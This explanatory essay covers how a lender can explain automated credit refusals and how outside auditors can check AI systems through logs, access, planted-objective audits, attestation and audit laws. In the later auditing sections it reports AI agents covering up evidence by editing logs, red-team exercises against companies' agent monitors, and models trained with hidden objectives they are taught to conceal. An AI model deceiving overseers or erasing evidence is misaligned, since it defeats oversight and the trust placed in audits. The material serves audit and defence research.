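The lender refuses about 30,000 people a year, so software has to write its refusal letters. One letter goes to the applicant who had used 80% of her credit limit and missed two payments. The lender's EBM put her probability of default at 0.45, and the lender refuses anyone above 0.30. Her letter should give the true reasons, help her find mistakes in her file and show what would have led to approval.

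### From a decision record to a sentence

Huynh and colleagues tried their explainability-by-design workflow on two cases. In one, developed with a credit rating agency, a bank refuses a credit-card application after checking a credit report. In the other, developed with a local education authority, the authority allocates school places by comparing parents' preferences with each school's ranking criteria. Over a million UK parents apply for places each year, and the decision letters contain little explanation of why a child did not get a place at their first-choice school.

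The workflow goes like this:

1. A domain expert, such as a lawyer, lists every explanation the organization owes. Each entry names the reader and the least the explanation must contain, and includes a sample text.
2. An engineer finds where that information arises in the system and writes patterns with blanks, such as "record ___ came from data provider ___". Software fills in the blanks from the system's logs, which gives the provenance of each decision.
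3. The engineer writes queries that start at a decision and follow the links back, for example to every credit record behind it.
4. The engineer turns each sample text into a sentence template and connects its variable parts to a query. One template lists the records that affected "your credit score". A setting changes "your" to "the borrower's" when the reader works for the bank.
5. The organization's staff and other stakeholders check whether the finished explanations suit their readers.

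This kind of query shows which records the system used, but not how much each one mattered or whether it helped or hurt. If a letter told an applicant that her salary and a late payment had affected her score, she couldn't tell that the salary had helped. Huynh and colleagues leave explaining the model's inner workings to other methods, whose results an engineer can add to the record. The lender can add the terms of its EBM, which are exact.

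The table shows how much engineering the two cases took.

| | Credit card | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Required explanations | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Engineering time | 29.6 person-days | 3.2 person-days |
| Time per sentence | 6.5 hours | 2 hours |

The credit-card figure includes some of the work on software that the school case then reused. Huynh and colleagues consider two hours an upper bound because their engineers had no graphical tools, but another organization could need longer. The engineers were three of the paper's authors, and they worked with simulated decisions. The figures also exclude writing the requirements, validating the explanations and connecting the software to a real system.

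Eight people from the credit agency and four from a school admissions team gave overwhelmingly positive feedback on the explanations. But they were responding as staff, so their approval doesn't show that a refused applicant or a disappointed parent would understand the explanations.

### Templates or generated text

Huynh and colleagues chose templates over generative AI because a legally required explanation must be precise and not misleading, and generated text can be false or biased. Their argument still holds for refusal letters, even though language models have improved since then. The hint tests showed that a model's account of a decision can leave out what caused it.

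A true reason can still mislead if it is only one of several. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which evaluates language models' explanations of refused requests, warns that a benefits applicant who learns only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. It recommends naming every reason, or at least saying that there is more than one.

Templates are also easier to check. An employee can approve a sentence once, and software can then confirm that every letter takes its facts from the record, whereas someone would have to check the wording of each generated letter. A bad template can mislead thousands of people before anyone notices, but the lender can find all of those letters and correct them together. A language model could help by drafting templates for a person to approve.

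### Searching for the smallest change

Under the lender's own requirement, every refusal letter includes a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss three uses for such explanations: to understand a decision, to contest it and to alter a future one. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) gives the usual definition, which treats the explanation as the result of a search. For an applicant with data *x*, the program looks for the alternative *x*′ that would

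minimize *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to *M*(*x*′) = approve.

*M* is the model, and *d* measures how big the change is. The lender has to choose *d* because the model's inputs have different units. It could divide each change by how much that input typically varies among applicants. If utilization typically varies by 25 percentage points and missed payments by 1, a fall in utilization from 80% to 50% has a size of 1.2, and removing two missed payments has a size of 2. The search should also skip impossible changes, such as a lower age.

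The EBM makes this search easy because the program only has to look up new values and add them. For the applicant, everything except utilization and its interaction with missed payments adds up to −1.3.

| Utilization | Its own term | Interaction | Total log-odds | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (actual) | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.45 | Refuse |
| 60% | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0.33 | Refuse |
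| 50% | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0.29 | Approve |
| 30% | −0.2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 | Approve |
| 0% | +0.6 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.33 | Refuse |

The applicant would have got the card easily at 30% utilization, but she would also have got it at 50%, which is a smaller change. A model could learn the pattern in the last row, odd as it may seem, if past customers with unused cards defaulted more often.

An applicant who read "You would have qualified at 50%" would probably assume that anything lower was at least as good. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that such natural readings can be false for a complex model, and proposes giving people an interpretation that is valid for that model. The lender can do this by testing every value and stating the whole range that leads to approval, here from 5% to 50%.

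Ranges may also be easier to learn from. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four conditions: no explanation, scores for the importance of each input, a counterfactual with a single value, and a counterfactual with a range. Only the range significantly improved both how well people understood the model and how much trust they showed in it.

### Several answers, and facts nobody can change

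Removing both missed payments from her record would also get the applicant the card. This counterfactual is useless as advice, but she needs it if the payments aren't hers. The lender should therefore run two searches, one over things she could change and one over records that could be wrong.

The lender also has to say whether a partial correction would be enough. Suppose one missed payment adds 0.6 instead of 1.1, and the interaction falls to 0.1. Her total would be −0.8 and her probability of default 0.31, just above the limit. If only one of the payments was an error, correcting it wouldn't get her the card.

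Under many benefit rules, unlike the lender's sum, failing any one condition is enough for a refusal. If a claimant's income is too high and she also moved to the city too recently, a truthful counterfactual has to change both. The lender's rerun test would catch a letter that mentioned only one.

*From Facts to Foils* (2025), a 17-participant study of smart homes, found that when a person couldn't change anything relevant, a counterfactual differed only in wording from an ordinary statement of causes. A school that ranks children by distance might tell a parent that her son would have got a place if the family had lived 200 metres closer. Few families would move for that, but the parent could check whether the authority had measured the distance correctly. The 200-metre figure would apply only to that year, because the cut-off depends on who else applied.

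### When the model changes

The applicant has a credit limit of €5,000 and owes €4,000. To get down to 50% of her limit, she has to repay €1,500. Suppose she does this over four months. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model on newer data with more defaults, which raises the baseline from −2.0 to −1.8. Her total is now −0.7 and her probability of default is 0.33, so the lender refuses her again. If she had repaid €2,500 and reached 30%, her total would have been −1.3, and she would have got the card.

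*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) recounts that Ferrario and Loi use the term "unfortunate counterfactual events" for cases where an applicant makes a recommended change but a model update has made it useless. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proves a trade-off between how much effort a change takes and how likely a model update is to make it useless. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, search for changes that would still work if the model shifted, and prove that the extra effort for the applicant is bounded.

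That method puts the burden of the lender's decision to retrain on the applicant. The lender could instead promise to use the old version of the model if she reapplies within six months. It would then take on some customers whom the new version rates as too risky. Before each update, the lender can estimate how many by testing the advice from recent letters on the new version and counting the cases where the advice fails.

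### The notice

With these choices, the applicant's letter could read:

> We have refused your credit-card application of 3 March. Our software made this decision, and no employee reviewed it. The software estimated a 45% risk that you would not repay, and we refuse applications above 30%. Two facts from a credit agency report of 1 March raised the estimate: you were using 80% of your credit limit (€4,000 of €5,000), and you missed two payments, in June and September last year. The software added a little more because both of these were true. Your income of €2,600 a month and your three years at the same address, both taken from your application form, lowered the estimate. If any of this is wrong, please tell us. We would have approved your application if your record had shown no missed payments, but correcting only one of the two would not have been enough. If our information is all correct,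 we would have approved your application had you been using between 5% and 50% of your limit, with everything else the same. At your present limit, that means owing between €250 and €2,500. If you reapply by 3 September, we will use the same version of our software, but we will check all your details again. You can ask a loan officer to reconsider this decision even if our information is correct, and you can tell the officer anything you think we should know. Please quote reference 4471.

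The notice has 17 sentences and list items. At the rate from the school case, the engineers would need about 34 hours to build them. Lawyers and testers would need additional time.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Most experiments on explanations study people who make decisions with an AI system's help, so the results apply more directly to the loan officer who handles objections than to the applicant.

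Two older studies showed that explanations can backfire. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people estimated New York apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, with either two or eight inputs, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when that would have helped them.

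Seeing the formula also made a serious error harder to notice. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who had seen the formula corrected the price less than people who hadn't. A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result. In the fourth experiment, a note that pointed out the apartment's unusual layout almost eliminated the difference, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

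Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, criticized earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help. In those studies, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together, so leaving the person out would have given the best results. Bansal and colleagues instead used an AI about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from a law-school admission test.

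On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 27 articles, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found a small average benefit on classification tasks. The effects below are differences between group averages, divided by how much individual scores typically vary.

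| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, only counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

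Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer, not the explanation. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.09 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The studies with the weakest methods report the largest gains, so the true effect may be smaller. The result for counterfactuals gives the lender little reason to expect them to make its loan officers more accurate. Counterfactuals could still help a refused applicant, because she isn't classifying anything.

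Explanations written by language models can make people rely more on an AI even when it is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that these explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide.

### When explanations helped

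Explanations are most useful to people who would otherwise have been wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 people without medical training to judge whether sentences from radiology reports described something normal. The explanation named the words behind the AI's answer, such as "clear". For sentences that the AI got right but most people got wrong without help, the majority answer was correct 88.9% of the time with explanations and 76.4% without them.

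Explanations also helped more on sentences where people felt less sure of themselves. The effect of the AI's own confidence is unclear. The paper's abstract says explanations worked better when the AI was confident, but its regression results show a significant effect only when the AI's confidence was low. The data is from 2019, and the AI was a simple classifier based on words and word pairs.

People can resist a bad explanation if they can judge the case themselves. In Bansal and colleagues' study, explanations improved accuracy by 5% on book reviews that the AI got wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and started to trust it less. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people corrected the model better when they had made their own estimates before seeing it. The lender could have its officers read the file and write down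 a provisional view before the software shows its score.

Showing the model's confidence may matter more than the style of explanation. In Cau and Spano's two experiments, on loan approval and job screening, the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of accuracy and over-reliance. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper* (2025), a summary of related work on loans, suggests that combining several styles of explanation may work better than using one. However, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, which reviews 20 papers on explainability, reports that several explanations at once can increase mental effort. A loan officer would probably do better with the EBM's few terms and a warning about anything unusual than with every available chart.

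### What a person needs to contest a decision

An applicant can understand a refusal and still have no way to challenge it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang, 2026) defines contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. A single counterfactual often doesn't give them enough, because the organization chooses which one to provide.

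Suppose the lender's model also penalized applicants from one postal district. A letter that told an applicant to reduce her utilization would be true and would pass the rerun test, but it would not tell her about the penalty. Huang proposes letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. The applicant could then change only her district and see whether the decision changed. Limiting the number of tries would make it harder to map the whole model and game it.

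*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that a refused loan applicant should be able to verify her data, test changes to her application and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The lender's notice covers the data and gives two tested changes, but no comparison. The lender could provide one without revealing other people's files by publishing approval rates for groups with similar scores and incomes.

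### Testing the notice before release

Readers' opinions of an explanation are easy to collect, but they can't replace the other tests. Bansal and colleagues found that 53% of people considered expert-written explanations of beer reviews useful and 38% considered the AI's own useful, yet the expert versions didn't significantly improve accuracy. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations by language models raised people's ratings of their own understanding in all seven scenarios, but those ratings don't show whether anyone understood more. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust by questionnaire, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation.

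*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study with experts, examines separately whether an explanation lets a person understand the decision, contest it and check that it was lawful. According to one of its sample explanations, the applicant would have good credit if "checking_account" were above 0.50. Someone could learn from this that the account mattered but still not know how much money to put in it.

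The lender can test each purpose on people who resemble its applicants by giving half of them the new notice and the other half a plain refusal with the same data and contact details.

| What to measure | How to test it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Readers rate how clear and respectful the notice is | Low ratings |
| Understanding | Readers predict the decision for new applicants | They do no better than the comparison group |
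| Ability to contest | Readers get a background story and a file with a planted mistake, and write an objection | Few find the mistake and ask for the right correction |
| Loan officers' error detection | Officers review recommendations, some of them wrong, with and without explanations | They overturn fewer wrong recommendations when they see explanations |

To test understanding, the lender could adapt the quiz in *Explanation Navigator* (2026). Participants study two sample applicants for a higher credit limit, with charts of what affected their scores, and then answer questions about two new applicants. They also judge whether the chart contains enough information to answer each question. The lender should include questions that its notice can't answer, such as whether a higher income would have been enough. A reader who confidently answers "yes" has drawn a conclusion that the notice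 doesn't support.

The groups have to be large enough to reveal a real difference. If 60% of people find the planted mistake with the plain refusal, and the lender hopes the new notice will raise that to 75%, it needs about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement.

For the officers, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring both overall performance and how well people recover from the AI's errors. Suppose officers review 100 files, and the software's recommendation is wrong in 20 of them. Without explanations, they accept 64 of the 80 right recommendations and overturn 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so they decide 76 files correctly. With explanations, they accept 70 and overturn 9, so they decide 79 correctly. Their overall accuracy improves, but three more people with a valid objection lose their case.

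## Giving outside auditors something to check

So far, the lender has run every test on itself. An outside auditor depends on the lender for nearly everything she needs, because it chooses which model file she examines, which records it keeps and which explanations it offers. To pass the audit, it could show her a model it no longer uses or delete the logs from its worst month.

A company can also tailor explanations to hide what a model relies on. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable wherever the giver and the receiver have opposed interests. Engineers debugging their own model want the truth about it, but a bank that has refused a loan expects the customer to use the explanation against it, so it has reason to prefer one that nobody can contest. Methods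 such as LIME and SHAP let the bank choose among many defensible settings, and an outsider cannot tell why it chose the ones it did.

Bordt and colleagues argue that testing the explanations doesn't solve this. At best, an examiner can confirm that an explanation is consistent with the decision. Usually, she would learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that anyone unwilling to give companies this much discretion should forbid opaque models for the purpose and require readable ones. The lender's EBM avoids the problem of ambiguous settings, but the auditor still has to establish that the EBM she was shown made the decisions.

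### What to record

An auditor needs the exact inputs and the model version to rerun one of the lender's decisions. She needs a much longer record for a language model that reads documents and uses tools.

| What to record | Example | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with source and time | The agency's report of 1 March | Whether the system used the right person's data |
| Model version, settings and random seed | The hash of the model file | Whether a rerun gives the same result |
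| Retrieved documents | The invoice the assistant read, as it was that day | Whether a changed document misled the model |
| Tool calls and their results | A request to pay €2,400 | What the system did, as opposed to what it wrote |
| Human changes | An officer overturns a refusal and gives a reason | Who made the final decision |

The system should save a copy of each document it retrieves, optionally with a hash, because a web address is little use once the page has changed.

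The lender's log traces data back only to the point where the lender received it. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose recording the whole pipeline around a decision, including the chain of inputs that led to it and the effects that followed, across every organization involved. Suppose a phone company confuses two customers and reports a missed payment to the credit agency, which passes it to the lender. The lender's log shows only that the agency supplied the record. To find the original mistake, an investigator also needs the agency's log, showing when, from whom and on what terms the agency received the record.

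Singh and colleagues observe that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses from one organization to another. The researchers care less about how each program works internally than about which organization is responsible and who owes the applicant an explanation. But no single company can build a record of all this. The lender could require the agency to keep one as a condition of their contract, but it has no contract with the phone company.

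Accident investigators need similar records from robots. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry a device like an aircraft's flight recorder that continuously stores data from its sensors and its internal state. If a care robot knocked over a patient, investigators could see whether its sensors had detected her and what the robot was trying to do at the time.

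An AI agent with wide access to a company's computers might be able to edit its own logs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. The agent should therefore be able to add to its log only through a separate program, and have no permission to change or delete existing entries.

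### A log that nobody can secretly rewrite

The lender's own administrators may still have that permission. A hash tree lets an outsider detect their changes without holding a copy of the log. It works like this:

1. A program calculates the hash of every entry in the log.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves half as many.
3. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root.
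4. The lender signs and dates the root and sends it to the auditor the same day.

With 1,000,000 entries, the program needs 20 rounds of pairing, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. Suppose the auditor received the root in March and asks in October for the entry on one refused applicant. The lender gives her the entry and 20 hashes. She hashes the entry, joins the result with the first of the 20 hashes, and hashes the pair. She then repeats this step with each remaining hash in order. If she ends with the root she received in March, the entry was in the log then and nobody has changed it since. A changed entry would have a different hash, which would change every hash above it, including the root.

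Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 20 × 32 = 640 bytes. If entries averaged 2,000 bytes, the whole log would be 2 gigabytes. A similar short proof can show that October's log still begins with everything in March's, so the lender cannot drop old entries either.

Log entries about people are sensitive, and someone could work out a short entry by hashing guesses until one matches the stored hash. The program should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. When the lender has to delete an applicant's data, it can erase the entry and its random number but keep the hash, so auditors can still verify the rest of the tree.

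Like a signature, the proof shows that the entry has not changed since the lender sent the root, but not that it was true. An administrator could still alter an entry in the hours before the program calculates the root, or never log a decision.

To look for missing entries, the auditor needs a count from a source other than the log. Suppose the credit agency billed the lender for 100,000 reports last year and the log holds 99,400 decisions. The auditor can ask what happened to the other 600, some of which may be applications that people withdrew. The lender could also print the hash of each applicant's entry in the letter it sends them. An applicant whose hash isn't in the tree would have evidence that their record is missing or altered.

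If the auditor chooses the 299 refusals for the rerun test after she has the root, the lender can't tidy up those cases first.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes three phases in holding someone to account: giving information, debating it and passing judgment. A good log supplies much of the information. The auditor also needs employees who have to answer her questions, and someone must be able to impose consequences if the answers are bad.

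### How much an auditor gets to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. It calls the kinds in the last two rows of this table "outside-the-box" access because the evidence lies outside the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries (black-box) | The model's answers to her prompts | Test behaviour in situations she thinks of |
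| Internals (white-box) | Weights and activations, and permission to fine-tune | Search for hidden features, build stronger attacks, retrain the model to bring out abilities it normally conceals |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Look for poisoned or suspicious material |
| Documents and staff | Design records, internal test results, interviews | Check whether the company followed its own procedures |

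Companies worry that auditors with internal access could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work without taking a copy, either by sending their analysis programs to the company and getting back only the results, or by working at its offices under a strict contract.

Two assessments by METR show how much access can vary. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) could query the finished model and a "railfree" version, read the model's raw reasoning traces, and see OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Access to the model and its reasoning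 is better for testing what the model does, while access to internal documents and employees is better for testing the company's argument that the model is safe.

METR has also attacked companies' monitoring systems from the inside. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These exercises gave the companies specific faults to repair, but they don't show how many remain.

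### Looking for a planted objective

An audit of a real model is hard to judge because nobody knows what the auditors should have found. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers avoided this problem by planting an objective in a model for other teams to discover.

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The researchers wrote documents claiming that reward models have 52 strange preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a language model on these documents. They then rewarded it for acting on some of the preferences. It also began to act on others they had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models. Finally, they trained it not to admit this aim.

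Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three uncovered the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to elicit the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and failed to uncover the objective.

The experiment had only four teams, and the successful ones had both the weights and the data, so it can't show which kind of access explains their success. The data probably helped a great deal, since it contained the documents used to instill the objective. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, auditors would have no such documents to find.

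A 2026 successor, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues), allows many more comparisons. It consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly doesn't reveal its hidden behaviour. An AI agent audits the models, and the researchers vary its tools.

Internal access helped less here than the 2025 experiment might suggest. Tools for reading a model's internals were sometimes useful, but the agent did best with tools that only query the model, especially those that used another model to write many varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. An auditor therefore needs practice with a tool as well as access to the model, and human experts might use the internals better than this agent did.

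Sheshadri and colleagues also found that behaviours planted through documents were easier to discover than those planted through examples of the behaviour. The 2025 teams' target objective came largely from documents, so their success may overstate how well they would do in other cases. The narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger studied came from examples, and black-box auditors rarely uncovered them.

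Even a successful audit covers only the situations the auditors tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure such results are informative about other situations (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Proving which model ran

An auditor may examine a model file and find nothing wrong, but customers who reach the model over the internet still cannot tell whether the company runs that file. Attestation by secure hardware can give them evidence. A customer sends a random number to the company's server. A protected part of the processor hashes the program running inside it, and that program hashes the model it has loaded. The processor signs both hashes and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built into it. The customer checks the signature and compares the model's hash with the hash of the file the auditor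 examined. The random number prevents the company from reusing an old answer.

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that running large language models in the chip's protected mode usually slowed them down by less than a tenth. But the customer has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the building. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel processors by attaching a device to the memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The company that owns the server is best placed to do this, and it is also the company the customer wants to check.

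A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. It lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, which would suit a credit agency that keeps its formula secret. The agency first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. With each score, it then provides a proof that the committed model produces exactly that score from the applicant's data. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, and the check fails if the agency used a different model for that applicant.

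These proofs take far more computing than the calculations they prove. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved the output of language models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest took just under 15 minutes per proof, and each proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. That is too slow for a chatbot's replies, and the most advanced models are much larger. An auditor could still ask for proofs of a random sample of answers, as long as the company had committed to its model and answers beforehand. Proofs for a small model like the lender's, which looks up a few values and adds them, would take much less computing.

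*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to explanations. It proves that a company calculated a LIME explanation correctly from its committed model, which took up to about a minute and a half for small neural networks. The proof prevents the company from inventing an explanation or changing the method after seeing an awkward result. But the company could still commit in advance to a range for LIME's altered copies that tends to give harmless reasons, so the proof answers only part of Bordt and colleagues' objection.

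Neither technique shows whether the model is fair or free of backdoors, or whether its input was true. A company can also run the approved model for customers who ask for proof and a different model for everyone else, unless it has to provide proof for every decision.

### Who can demand an audit

The table shows the position in November 2026.

| Law or pledge | Whom it covers | What it requires | Status |
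|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | An independent audit every year | Signed in July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want a state designation | Expertise and independence; nothing from developers | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law | Registration and independence | Signed in September 2026; compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
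| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Access for an evaluation, if the European Commission orders one | Powers apply from 2 August 2026 |
| White House accord | Six AI companies | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed in September 2026; voluntary |

Illinois is the first US state to require such audits. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* expects it to apply to only a handful of developers. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own published safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the company must publish a summary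 and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and give the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

This audit checks compliance, so an auditor could find that a company had followed every procedure in its framework and never search the model for a hidden objective. Cooley also warns companies that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. This may encourage companies to fix faults before the audit, but also to write less down.

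California has not gone as far. Neither of its new AI laws makes a developer hire an auditor, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. The final text of SB 813, as reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that no one has to undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in the state. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Its one incentive for developers is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit to the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive.

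California does regulate the auditors. Under AB 1405, they may not evaluate their own earlier work or have financial interests that would impair their objectivity. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limitations. Auditors who want the state's designation under SB 813 may accept payment from the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result.

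An executive order of 18 September brought some deadlines forward. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives two different dates for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also called for advice on placing designated auditors inside frontier companies, so California may later require more.

The European Commission has stronger powers, but doesn't have to use them. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever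 is higher.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. The companies have carried out their pledges differently.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels investigate narrow questions and need its approval to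 publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Their terms, as quoted by the commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are narrower:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that OpenAI could detect it if a model reasoned about doing so.
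- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and may sample its checkpoints and training records.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the insides of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

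OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi welcomes them but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, they can talk only to certain employees, and none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired make the same criticism. They have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support their main point, because a six-week project with an agreed scope gives evaluators less access than an employee has.

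The publication terms matter as much as access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something is missing but not what it is.

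Both companies choose their own evaluators, and financial ties can complicate the choice. Anthropic's first named partner was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

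None of these laws or pledges would lead to an outside audit of the invented lender, because it doesn't build frontier models and, under the AI Act, credit-scoring providers assess their own compliance. But Singh and colleagues point out that the GDPR lets regulators carry out data protection audits. After a complaint, an official could ask for the refused applicant's log entry, the 20 hashes that go with it and the model file, and rerun the decision herself.
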